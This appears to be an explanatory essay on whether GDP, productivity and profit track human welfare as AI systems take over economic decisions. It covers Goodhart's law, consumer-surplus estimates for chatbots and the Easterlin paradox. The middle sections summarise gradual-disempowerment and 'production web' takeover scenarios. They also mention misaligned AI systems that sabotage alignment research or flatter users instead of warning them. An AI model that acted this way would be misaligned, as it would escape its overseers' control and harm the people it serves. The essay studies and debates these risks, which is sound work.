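# Whether economic metrics track human welfare when AI systems optimise them

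## What GDP, productivity and profit measure, and what welfare means

Firms use economic metrics such as sales, costs and profit to judge how they are doing, and governments use gross domestic product (GDP) and productivity. Economists have argued since the 1930s about how well such metrics track human welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become part of this argument because firms and public offices now give AI systems measurable goals to pursue, often by making decisions that employees used to make. Some writers expect economic growth to stop tracking welfare once this has gone far enough. Others hold that growth still tracks welfare or even understates improvements in it. A third group wants different targets, such as the indicators that the United Nations put forward in 2026.

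Suppose a woman in her fifties gives up a full-time job to look after her father at home. Charles and David Goodhart discuss a case like this in The Spectator's *GDP has lost its usefulness as a measure of productivity*. GDP falls by part of what she produced at work and by the fee a care home would have charged. But they argue that the father is in most cases much happier in his own home. If she returned to her job and he moved into a care home against his wishes, GDP would rise on both counts and he would be worse off.

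People can also gain while GDP hardly moves. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis, Eggers and colleagues (2026) used online choice experiments to estimate how much money US adults would want for going a month without AI chatbots. The mean rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The number of adult users grew from 98 million to 115 million over the same period, so the yearly total rose from $116 billion to $172 billion. That total is an estimate of consumer surplus, the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. GDP records no purchase when someone uses a free plan, although it does count subscriptions and spending on data centres. Avinash Collis compares a surplus of $97 billion in 2024 with about $7 billion of US revenue. Keen users account for much of the estimated surplus, though, as the median was only $11.40 even in 2026.

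### Three routes to one total

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period. "Final" means that whatever one firm buys from another and uses up is not counted separately, because the price the last buyer pays already includes its value.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates GDP in three ways (BEA, 2025). The best known, the expenditure approach, adds consumer spending, business investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracts imports (C + I + G + X − M). It subtracts imports because the spending data include foreign goods as well as domestic ones. The income approach adds up wages, profits and the other incomes and costs that arise in production. The production approach subtracts the inputs each industry used from its gross output, then adds up the results.

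A simple example shows why the three ways of measuring GDP should agree. A miller with no suppliers sells flour to a baker for $40, and the baker sells bread to households for $100. Final spending is $100. The mill adds $40 of value and the bakery adds $60, so output is also $100. If the miller pays $30 in wages and keeps $10, and the baker pays $40 in wages and keeps $20, total income is $70 of wages plus $30 of profit, which is again $100. In real accounts the three results differ a little because they draw on separate and imperfect data. The official US *Glossary "G"* lists the gap between income and spending as the statistical discrepancy. Allin, Coyle and Jackson, in *Moving beyond GDP is key to tackling a world in crisis*, trace GDP's authority to the fact that it measures output, spending and income at once.

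Profit is what a firm has left after its costs. The labour share is the fraction of income or output that goes to workers, which is 70% in this example. Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour worked. Suppose the baker installs a machine (ignoring its price), dismisses half the staff and bakes as much bread as before. Bakery wages fall to $20 and bakery profit rises to $40. The bakery's productivity and profit have both doubled, GDP is still $100, and the labour share of the whole economy has fallen to 50%. Whether anyone is worse off depends a good deal on what the dismissed workers do next, which none of these figures measures.

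The labour share and productivity are tied together by arithmetic:

labour share = total pay ÷ value of output = pay per hour ÷ value of output per hour

When hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of output per hour, the labour share falls, even if pay is rising. This has happened recently in the US. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm business was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, while real hourly pay was 0.7% higher. The labour share was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives 66.2% for the end of 1960. Profits have risen, by 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, as Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers*. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks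 the productivity gains so far predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, so these changes should not all be attributed to AI.

### What the totals leave out

Unlike everything in the toy economy, much of what people live on has no price or buyer. *Beyond the market*, from ESCoE, a British research centre for economic statistics, divides the day into paid work, unpaid work such as cooking and childcare, and consumption, including leisure and sleep. GDP leaves out the unpaid services and puts no value on free time.

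GDP and productivity do not count the value of leisure. If a whole workforce chooses to stop working Fridays and output falls in proportion, GDP drops by a fifth and productivity stays the same, although people may have wanted the time more than the goods. Both figures would be the same if employers had cut those hours against the workers' will.

GDP is also the same whichever households get the income. Statisticians can break down household income, consumption and wealth by income group, as the United Nations' *National accounts and measures of wellbeing and sustainability* recommends, but the headline figure does not show this. The document is a draft chapter for the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics. It says GDP "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of wellbeing". Comments that the United Nations collected on a companion chapter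 proposed the milder phrase "there are limitations".

Free goods are hard to measure because there are at least two ways to count them. Consumer surplus measures what a good is worth to its users. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, stay closer to ordinary accounting and treat free content as barter, in which users in effect receive it in exchange for taking in advertising or marketing. By their method, free entertainment would have added only 0.04 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 1929 and 1995, but they find a substantial effect in recent years, with breaks in the trend around 1995 and 2022.

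An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the decider does not pay for or receive. Damage to nature is the textbook example. If a factory pays nothing for its smoke, the harm lowers neither its profit nor GDP. *GDP's Wicked Spell* (Philipsen, 2015), a historian's attack on growth as a goal, adds that clean-up counts as output, so making a mess and removing it can together raise GDP. The rulebook's new edition partly addresses this complaint. Plans in United Nations (2024) make net domestic product the "conceptually preferred measure" of growth, for use alongside GDP. This measure subtracts the wear on buildings and machines and the depletion of natural resources. Countries have a target date of 2029–30 for adopting the new rules, according to United Nations (2025) slides.

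Simon Kuznets, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, drew up the first official US estimates of national income. He wrote the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) for a Senate that had no reliable measure of how far the Depression had shrunk the economy. In it he warned that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces the surrounding passages. Kuznets put the unpaid work of family members first among the items his estimates left out. He also gave examples of the inferences he was warning about, such as that a 30% fall in national income means a 30% fall in welfare, or that a country with twice another's income is twice as well off. He allowed that such claims could be true, but only with "a host of 'ifs'".

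By 1937 Kuznets wanted to go further and subtract whatever was "dis-service rather than service", including armaments, but he lost the argument. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle's explanation that the president would soon want to know the country's total capacity to produce, and would not want a figure in which arms spending looked like a loss.

Stanley Lebergott, a later economist, took the opposite view. According to Wesleyan Magazine's *A Sparkling Work of Scholarship* (2015), he saw no grounds for excluding any purchase from the nation's welfare. He included luxuries, as well as defence and police, which economists from Kuznets onwards had wanted to exclude because they only protect people from harm. Better statistics would not have settled this, because Kuznets and Lebergott disagreed about what welfare is.

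### Three accounts of welfare

Lebergott's position is close to the account of welfare that economists use most, which holds that a person's life goes better when she gets more of what she prefers, and that what she will pay for is evidence of what she prefers. GDP fits this account better than it fits any other, and consumer surplus fits it better still. But both weight preferences by money, so a rich person's whim can count for more than something a poor person needs.

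Martin, in *GDP and Welfare*, explains welfare as a person's overall happiness or satisfaction. The second account measures this by asking people to rate their own happiness or satisfaction with life. Easterlin (1974), in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?*, was an early user of such ratings to test whether growth makes lives better.

The third account, from the economist Amartya Sen, concerns capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. The draft chapter from the United Nations includes capabilities, which it describes as the freedom and possibilities people have to satisfy their needs, but says nobody has established how they relate to the consumption of market goods.

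The same change in a person's life can be a gain, a loss or neither, depending on which of the three accounts of welfare is used. Suppose a retired man lets an AI assistant run his bank account, shopping and appointments. He chose it freely and would pay a lot to keep it, so by his preferences he is better off. In surveys he still rates his life at seven out of ten, so his reported wellbeing has not changed. After two years he can no longer check a statement or dispute a charge himself, so on the capabilities account he has lost something. A defender of the assistant would reply that his capabilities have grown, since he now gets more done than he ever did alone. That seems right as long as he has access to the assistant and it acts as he would wish. GDP includes his subscription whichever account is right.

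### Goodhart's law

GDP can be a fair guide to welfare without measuring it directly. A speaker quoted by Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) grants that GDP does not measure happiness, freedom or love, but points out that it correlates with health and many other things people care about. This is a serious reply to present-day critics of GDP who follow Kuznets, and the correlation may be good enough for ordinary purposes. But a correlation observed when nobody was optimising GDP may not hold once somebody starts to.

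Central bankers found this out in the 1970s. They could not set inflation directly, so they tried to control it through the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far had the steadiest relation to national income in cash terms, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity" of this sort "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the first to contain Goodhart's law. The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

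In the first-person account that *Goodhart's law* (2018) reprints, Goodhart calls his law a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. The oil shock of 1973–74 would have upset many of these statistical relations anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst in the series that the banks had chosen as targets. Some of this could happen without any pressure on the series, because the one that has fitted best so far has probably fitted partly by luck (later writers distinguish four forms of the law, and this is one). Changes in behaviour matter most for policy. People who know the target have a reason to change what they do to meet it, and the authority that set it has a reason to ignore this and announce a success. *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025), a blog post, gives the example of surgery waiting times, where restarting the clock makes the target look met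 while patients go on waiting.

### Who optimises what

Hardly any AI systems are instructed to raise GDP, though politicians hope they will. *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (The News International, 2026) describes the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve as betting that AI-driven productivity will make the country richer and ease worries about its debt. Organisations give their AI systems narrower goals. Firms use firm-level metrics, such as sales from a shop's recommender, a telephone company's customer service costs, or the time people spend watching a video platform. Public offices use administrative metrics, such as money saved or cases closed. GDP and productivity are national metrics, which statisticians compile afterwards from activity across the economy.

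Gains on the small goals don't simply add up to a change in GDP. A shop's extra sales to households raise GDP, except for the part of their value that was imported. When a firm pushes down its supplier's price, its own costs and the supplier's revenue fall by the same amount, so total value added doesn't change unless someone produces more. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a thousand claims can report a saving, but the refusals don't directly change GDP, because benefits are transfers and enter GDP only when the recipients spend them.

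A metric can therefore diverge from welfare in different ways, which affect how much reason a company has to correct the problem. If the telephone company's system closes complaints without solving them, the metric fails the company as well as its customers, and once enough customers leave, the company has a reason to fix it. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers. A delivery company's routing system may save fuel by sending vans down a quiet street all night. The company's figures are accurate, but the residents lose sleep and cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

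The toy bakery has a different problem. Income has moved from wages to profit, even though the bread is good, the customers are content, no cost has fallen on a neighbour, and every figure in the accounts is right. An engineer would find no faulty target, because nobody gave the machine, the bakery or the statistician the task of making sure the bakers could still buy bread.

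## The view that growth will stop serving people once it no longer needs them

After the toy bakery replaced half its staff, wages still made up half of the country's income. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if machines replaced nearly everyone. They think the economy could keep growing while people lost influence over what it produces and, in the worst case, the ability to feed themselves. They call this loss disempowerment. It could happen without a machine revolt, through the combined effect of firms, governments and households each handing over work and decisions because they benefited from doing so.

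### What ties an economy to people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that US consumer spending is around 70% of GDP and pay for labour around 60%. People therefore make and buy most things, and their wants and abilities shape both sides of the market. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work.

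They describe labour's 60% share as remarkably stable for over a century. That overstates its stability in recent decades, since the official US series for nonfarm business has hit a record low, though that series covers less of the economy. But the argument depends only on labour still mattering a great deal today, which it does.

People steer this economy explicitly when they boycott a company, go on strike, refuse to work in certain industries or give to charity. They also steer it implicitly, without meaning to, because production depends on them. An employer who needs staff has to pay them and accommodate their wish for weekends off, and a government that needs a skilled workforce has a reason to run schools. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit steering may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

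If AI systems could do people's jobs, dockers could no longer close a port by striking, because the cranes would run without them. A company that most people would be ashamed to work for could use software instead of employees. Boycotts would also lose force, since households without wages would have less spending to withdraw. And firms would no longer have to make life tolerable for workers they didn't need.

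Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking around them. This is their answer to the objection that machines have been replacing workers for two centuries and the workers found other jobs. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate, and AI systems increasingly do both. How far wages would fall depends on how much work machines still can't do, which economists have tried to model.

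### Why firms would keep going

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the main pressure to replace people with AI is competition. If an insurer has a person check every claim while a rival uses AI to settle claims in seconds and charges less, the first insurer must follow or lose business. AI systems are also easy to copy, which adds to the pressure. A claims assessor takes years to train, but a firm with one good AI assessor can run ten thousand copies for the price of the computing.

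Gaps in regulation also encourage automation. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to employees but not to software. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), who want a tax on AI use, point out in *Position* that governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital. A firm can therefore save money by automating even when the software is no better than the employee. Finally, once students and employers expect software to do claims work, they stop investing in the skills for it. The resulting shortage of trained people gives firms another reason to automate.

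Some of these pressures would be much easier to remove than others. A legislature could end the tax advantage in one budget, but it cannot make software expensive to copy. Competition is somewhere in between, because a country can apply the same rule to all its insurers at once, but Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't.

### Richer with less say, or simply poorer

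Relative disempowerment is the milder outcome. People stay well off, and may get much richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. Decades later, with the same population, it produces 1,000 and households buy 140. GDP has risen tenfold and household consumption has doubled, but households' share of output has fallen from 70% to 14%. Much of the rest might be data centres and power stations that serve other automated firms. Statisticians count their construction as investment, so it raises GDP whether or not any household benefits.

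This is how growth could hide the change: most of the figures in the accounts would look splendid.

It isn't obvious that anyone in this example is worse off. Households have twice as many goods, which is a gain if welfare means satisfied preferences. Kulveit and colleagues still call the outcome an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life never drops below today's level, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards ends they choose. Their objection is close to a judgement about capabilities. Someone who cares only about reported happiness could accept the whole forecast without objecting to the outcome.

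Absolute disempowerment is harder to dismiss, because people cannot secure basic needs even though the economy looks rich. This could happen if automated firms outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, which are hard to produce more of. Food and heating would then become more expensive even as computing gets cheaper. In the example, household spending doubled, but if rent and food now cost four times as much, most households are poorer. Real GDP can still rise, because statisticians adjust it for the prices of everything the economy produces, including data centres. Suppliers may also stop selling goods that few people can still afford. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a population with endless virtual entertainment but too few necessities, and compare it to cattle on an industrial farm.

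The argument is weakest in its step from relative to absolute disempowerment. People whose spending grows more slowly than someone else's will starve only if their incomes also fall behind the price of necessities, and voters, owners and governments then all fail to respond.

### Two earlier versions

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano expected machine learning to improve people's ability to "get what we can measure", leading to a slow catastrophe. His argument applies Goodhart's law to a whole civilisation. He also thought that training could produce patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, as competition does among living things, and that these could eventually cause sudden breakdowns. He thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely to begin with a powerful, malicious system surprising its makers.

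The AI systems Christiano describes do damage because they pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder claim that society could gradually stop serving human interests even while each AI system does what its users ask.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines management software so good that managers automate their own jobs. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The workers they replace get generous retirement packages, and everyone enjoys cheap goods. In one version of the story, some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies, and their GDP, export revenue and supply of goods to citizens all boom. Stricter countries follow or lose significance.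 Courts that judge companies by consumer welfare find hardly any harm. Meanwhile, the companies use up farmland, drinking water and finally the oxygen in the air.

Critch tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers go first and whether the banks keep up. All three versions end the same way because competitive pressure drives them, whoever takes each step. If he is right, shutting down or repairing one company's AI would not be enough to prevent that ending. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put an additional 50% chance on people gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

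This story leaves out the shareholders. The companies are hugely productive, and shareholders who are running out of air have every reason to spend their dividends on it. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of their early training, which suggests that they no longer pursue what their owners want. But then the software has gone wrong in a familiar way, and competition mainly explains why people installed it in such a hurry. A defender could say that every board told its software to act too fast for the board to check, because its rivals had done the same, and that all the boards came to regret it. That could happen, but it would be a failure to reach an agreement, and the story gives little reason why people with so much at stake would wait so long to reach one.

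### The owners are still customers

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, makes this point against Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people as a whole don't lose their spending power when they lose their wages. If software earns nothing, the money that used to go on wages becomes income from capital, and people own the capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them. If it didn't, governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Of the two opening figures, the 60% could therefore fall to zero while the 70% stayed the same.

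*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for companies that AI systems run and people own, relies on a similar idea. The returns from automation have to go somewhere, and a human owner is not naturally inclined to let the company's assets serve the software's own ends. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Irwin and colleagues summarise, also describe a stage in which labour's share falls a long way but people remain the main consumers. Consumption shifts to AI systems only in a later stage, which Irwin and colleagues set aside because it occurs only in the most extreme forecasts.

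This is the best of the economic objections. It shows that an economy can stop paying workers and still cater to human wants, but they may be the wants of very few people. Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of people would own the capital, and he expects economic power to become very concentrated. An economy that served a few thousand owners would look as healthy by GDP as one that served everybody. For most people, that is hardly better than what Kulveit and colleagues predict. The owners may not even live in the same country. In one scenario in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreigners come to own about 70% of the capital of a country that, like the UK, licenses its AI from abroad.

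Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the owners would stay in charge either. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was strong at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, a co-author, gave Robert Wiblin the further example of the monarchy, in which the king began by owning everything and ended as a figurehead. These examples don't fit the argument well. The aristocrats lost power to other people, and few of them went hungry. English kings gave up much of their power after a civil war, a beheading and a deposition, so the change was not a gradual drift. Davidson would add that future owners could have superhuman AI to invest for them.

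The ownership reply, however, relies heavily on the state. In a world without jobs, someone who lives off shares cannot earn back lost savings as an employee can, so she depends on courts and police to protect her property far more than she does now. Anyone who lives on transfers depends on the state completely.

The economist Tyler Cowen disputes the earlier premise that people steer the system at all. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He argues that one person has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, but that societies hardly ever unite like this. He expects the same of AI, and sees no real argument that AI systems would collude against people. He also thinks ownership will stay fairly spread out, because people were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek for very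 little money.

The objection about collusion fails because the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on it. The firms in their argument compete with each other. A lone individual is safe today partly because employers want her work and shops want her money, and in their argument she would lose both protections. Cowen's forecast of widespread ownership would answer the argument if it came true, because most people would still have money to spend.

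### AI systems that serve their users

Davidson also argues that people can hand over decisions without losing influence. Whether they do depends largely on alignment, meaning how far an AI system does what people want. A person with a well-aligned assistant can ask it where things are heading and what to do about it, and may end up with more control than she had when deciding everything herself. The same goes for presidents and the heads of AI companies. Davidson expects them to want truthful advice, and thinks there are few enough of them to strike a deal before they all lose power. He guesses that a scenario where everyone loses power even though alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

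He also doubts that a middling level of alignment would last, because fairly well-aligned systems would help researchers improve the next ones. Badly misaligned systems might sabotage that work, but the danger would then be an AI that seeks power, and the harm would not be gradual.

This argument is persuasive for someone whose AI assistant works for her. But an AI that works for a bank or a ministry may serve that institution perfectly and do nothing for the people who deal with it. People also ask for things that hurt them later. Davidson acknowledges this problem when he tries to build the best case for the view he rejects. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies whose customers prefer flattery to warnings. The customers come to believe that AI systems have a right to pursue their own projects, even worthless ones, and resent anyone who objects. Sensible investors keep their share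 for a time but become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

### Oil states and voters

If markets stop providing for people, voters can tell governments to step in. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people comfortable, but they worry about what it would do to the state. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it instead taxed AI profits and paid everyone an allowance, it would no longer need them, but they would depend on it. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, a risk the government might not face if machines did their jobs.

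The closest precedent is the rentier state, which gets more of its revenue from oil or similar sources than from taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use it as a model for a whole economy. They argue that governments now build schools because educated people earn more, and companies offer perks such as a laundry service to keep staff from leaving. Both reasons disappear when money no longer comes from people's work.

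Irwin and colleagues overstate the comparison when they write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries whose governments give citizens free schooling and health care but don't let them choose their ruler. The two countries are therefore poor evidence for absolute disempowerment, though fairly good evidence for relative disempowerment.

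Ross's 2015 literature review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer, increases certain kinds of corruption and helps to trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had earlier found no evidence of a resource curse on democracy, using data from 1800 to 2006 and allowing for lasting differences between countries. Andersen and Ross re-examined that analysis and found that oil did become an obstacle to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured revenue that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the damage comes from money that reaches the state without passing through its citizens, which is the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

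There are large exceptions. Norway, Canada and Denmark are major oil producers and stable liberal democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* summarises research by Thad Dunning, which found that in Latin America, oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it stayed one. On this evidence, revenue that doesn't come from taxing citizens does more to keep dictators in office than to bring down established democracies. That is encouraging for countries that are democracies when AI takes over much of the work. Pensioners are another encouraging case, since most no longer work but politicians still court them for their votes.

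But Norway's oil replaced only some of its taxes. The country still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and pensioners live in societies that need their children. No country has been able to do without its people altogether, so neither case can show how a government would behave if it didn't need them.

### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that makes matters worse and show people sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, they treat technology as if it developed by its own logic and people just adjusted to it. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

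People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that fear of what advanced AI will do could similarly bring on political movements and major conflict before the technology arrives. Countries might then diverge, and some might reverse course. Davidson argues more simply that a slow problem gives people time to understand it, and that if everyone stands to lose, everyone has a reason to act.

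Kulveit and colleagues expected some resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion, and that the more value a rule sacrifices, the harder people will try to get round it. This is plausible. The tobacco industry, which they mention, swayed policy and opinion for decades, though governments eventually taxed and regulated it heavily. But they don't estimate how strong the competition or the resistance would be. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell whether the drift would take ten years or two hundred, or whether it would stop while people were still comfortable. Jedlička doesn't estimate this either, and his alternative isn't altogether reassuring, since a society that fights over AI could keep its influence and still end up poorer and more violent.

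Some of this can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount these systems spend without supervision. GDP and productivity figures do not show any of these, so an economy in the early stages of relative disempowerment could have the same headline figures as one that was simply doing well.

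## The view that growth still tracks welfare, or understates it

Economists who trust GDP can reply to this forecast that GDP has tracked welfare well so far, since people in countries with a higher GDP per person tend to live longer and report more satisfaction. Some think GDP even understates progress, because it leaves out longer lives and free goods. On this view, AI will cause GDP to understate progress by more.

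### France, Singapore and the United States

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, test how closely GDP follows a broader measure of welfare. They imagine someone who will live her whole life as a random resident of a country, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor, how hard she will work or when she will die. They then ask what share of US consumption would make a life in the US, with its life expectancy, working hours and inequality, seem to her as good as a life in, say, France. That share, λ, is France's consumption-equivalent welfare. The measure treats welfare as the satisfaction of preferences and assumes, for simplicity, that everyone in the world has the same preferences.

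In its simplest form the calculation has four terms:

log λ = L × (e − e₀)/e₀ + log(c/c₀) + (v − v₀) − ½(σ² − σ₀²)

Here e is life expectancy, L is the value of a year of life in that country, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and σ² is the inequality of consumption (the variance of its logarithm). A small zero marks the US value. Inequality lowers welfare because an extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one, so a gamble on being either is worth less than having their average consumption for certain.

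In 2005 French GDP per person was 67% of the American figure, and consumption per person was 60%. But the French lived about three years longer, to about 80, and worked 535 hours a year per head of population, compared with 877 in the US. Consumption was also more equal in France, with a σ of 0.42 against 0.54, which adds about 6% to relative French welfare through the last term of the formula. When Jones and Klenow replaced the formula's shortcuts with detailed household surveys, they estimated French welfare at 92% of the US level.

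Across the 13 countries for which they had such surveys, the correlation between welfare and GDP per person was 0.98. With cruder data for 152 countries, it was 0.96. Yet the two measures typically differed by about 35% in the 13 countries. Gaps of that size barely lower the correlation because incomes vary far more between countries, with average income in the US more than 64 times that in Malawi. So GDP reliably shows that people live better in France than in Malawi, but it is a poor guide to whether they live better in France than in the US.

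GDP also understated progress. In seven countries with surveys from both the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare grew by 3.1% a year and income by 2.1%, and longer lives account for the difference.

The correlation is partly a result of how the welfare measure is constructed, since consumption is its main component and also the largest part of GDP. The measure also leaves out illness, public safety, political freedom and the natural environment. *Air quality in welfare accounting* adds pollution to the measure and finds that leaving pollution out can make a country's relative welfare look substantially too high or too low.

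The consumption share matters most for the dispute about AI. In the 13 countries, households and governments together consumed between 66% and 92% of income. Singapore, which is not among them, consumed less than half. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* puts its income at 117% of the US level and its welfare at 57%, partly because people there also work long hours. In the imaginary economy, output rises tenfold while household consumption only doubles. If life expectancy, leisure and inequality stayed the same, welfare on Jones and Klenow's measure would double, and GDP would exaggerate the improvement fivefold. Their correlation is therefore good evidence only about economies that spend most of their output on people.

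### Whether growth makes people happier

Jones and Klenow assume that more consumption makes life better. Richard Easterlin's work with happiness ratings led to the Easterlin paradox. In its modern form, the paradox is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but countries that grow faster over the long run don't become happier faster. The usual explanation is that people judge their lives by a standard that rises with everyone else's income.

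Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, replied that early researchers had too few countries and surveys too noisy to detect a link between income and wellbeing, and had mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence that no link existed. They compared wellbeing with the logarithm of income, which counts a doubling equally whether it starts from $1,000 or $50,000. On that scale, they found no income level beyond which wellbeing stopped rising with income. The same proportional gap in income went with about the same gap in wellbeing between people in one country as between countries. Their estimates for growth over time were similar but much less certain.

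The newest large study, *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026), does not settle the dispute for rich countries. It uses Gallup surveys from 2009 to 2019, in which 1.5 million people in 158 countries placed their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Doubling a person's income is associated with a rise of about 0.3 points. Average scores also rose as GDP grew in poor countries, but the study found no significant link over time in rich ones.

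The finding of "no significant link" in rich countries does not rule out a large effect. In the simplest version of the analysis, the estimate for rich countries was 1.2 points for each unit of log GDP, larger than the 0.9 for poor countries. But its standard error was 0.8, so the true figure could be zero or very large. The estimate drops to about 0.3 when the analysis holds social support, health, freedom, generosity and corruption constant. If growth pays for better health, though, holding health constant removes part of growth's effect. Oparina and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show which causes which.

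O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, objects to using such short periods. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a decade of data may mostly reflect the business cycle. Over longer periods, India's life satisfaction stagnated through a boom, and Brazil's rose only modestly while its GDP more than doubled. O'Connor also cites earlier work with Easterlin in which, even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point.

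An extra 1% a year for 100 years multiplies income by only 2.7, so this effect is larger than it sounds. In Oparina and colleagues' data, a country 2.7 times as rich as another scores about three-quarters of a point higher, and neither side disputes that richer countries are happier. O'Connor's largest estimate implies an even bigger increase in happiness for the same proportional increase in income. The hundred-year figure therefore doesn't support the paradox, though the smaller estimates may.

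People may also have changed how they interpret the ladder. A woman might put herself on step seven in both 1975 and 2005, but in 2005 rate her 1975 life as a five. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use retrospective answers like this to correct for people reinterpreting the scale. After the correction, Americans' wellbeing rose on par with GDP from the 1950s to the early 2000s, which would remove the paradox in the country where Easterlin first found it. But the correction relies on memory, and people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than they found it at the time.

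### Putting a price on free chatbots

The claim that GDP misses much of the benefit of AI rests mainly on GDP-B, a method that Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues developed to count benefits (the B) as well as sales. They ask people how much they would have to be paid to go without a good for a while. Someone who gives up a paid good also saves its price, so the sum she asks for is her consumer surplus, the good's value to her minus what she pays for it.

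For *What is Generative AI Worth?* they surveyed 1,491 US users of AI tools in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person accepted or refused a single offer for a month without them, which the computer picked at random from seven sums between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

share of users who keep access when offered p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + (p/m)ᵇ)

Half of users accept at m dollars, so m is the median, and b sets how quickly the rest accept as the offer rises. The mean is the area under this curve up to $500.

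The mean and the median for March 2026 lead to very different totals:

Mean: $124.50 × 12 months × 115 million users ≈ $172 billion a year

Median: $11.40 × 12 months × 115 million users ≈ $16 billion a year

Only the mean gives an estimate of total surplus. The second line shows what the total would be if everyone valued chatbots as the middle user does, and it is close to the $14.2 billion that chatbot companies were forecast to earn from consumers worldwide in 2025. The large surplus therefore comes from a minority who value chatbots much more than the middle user does. The median valuation was about $37 higher among frequent users than among infrequent ones. Income made little difference to valuations, which answers part of the complaint that consumer surplus gives more weight to rich people's wishes.

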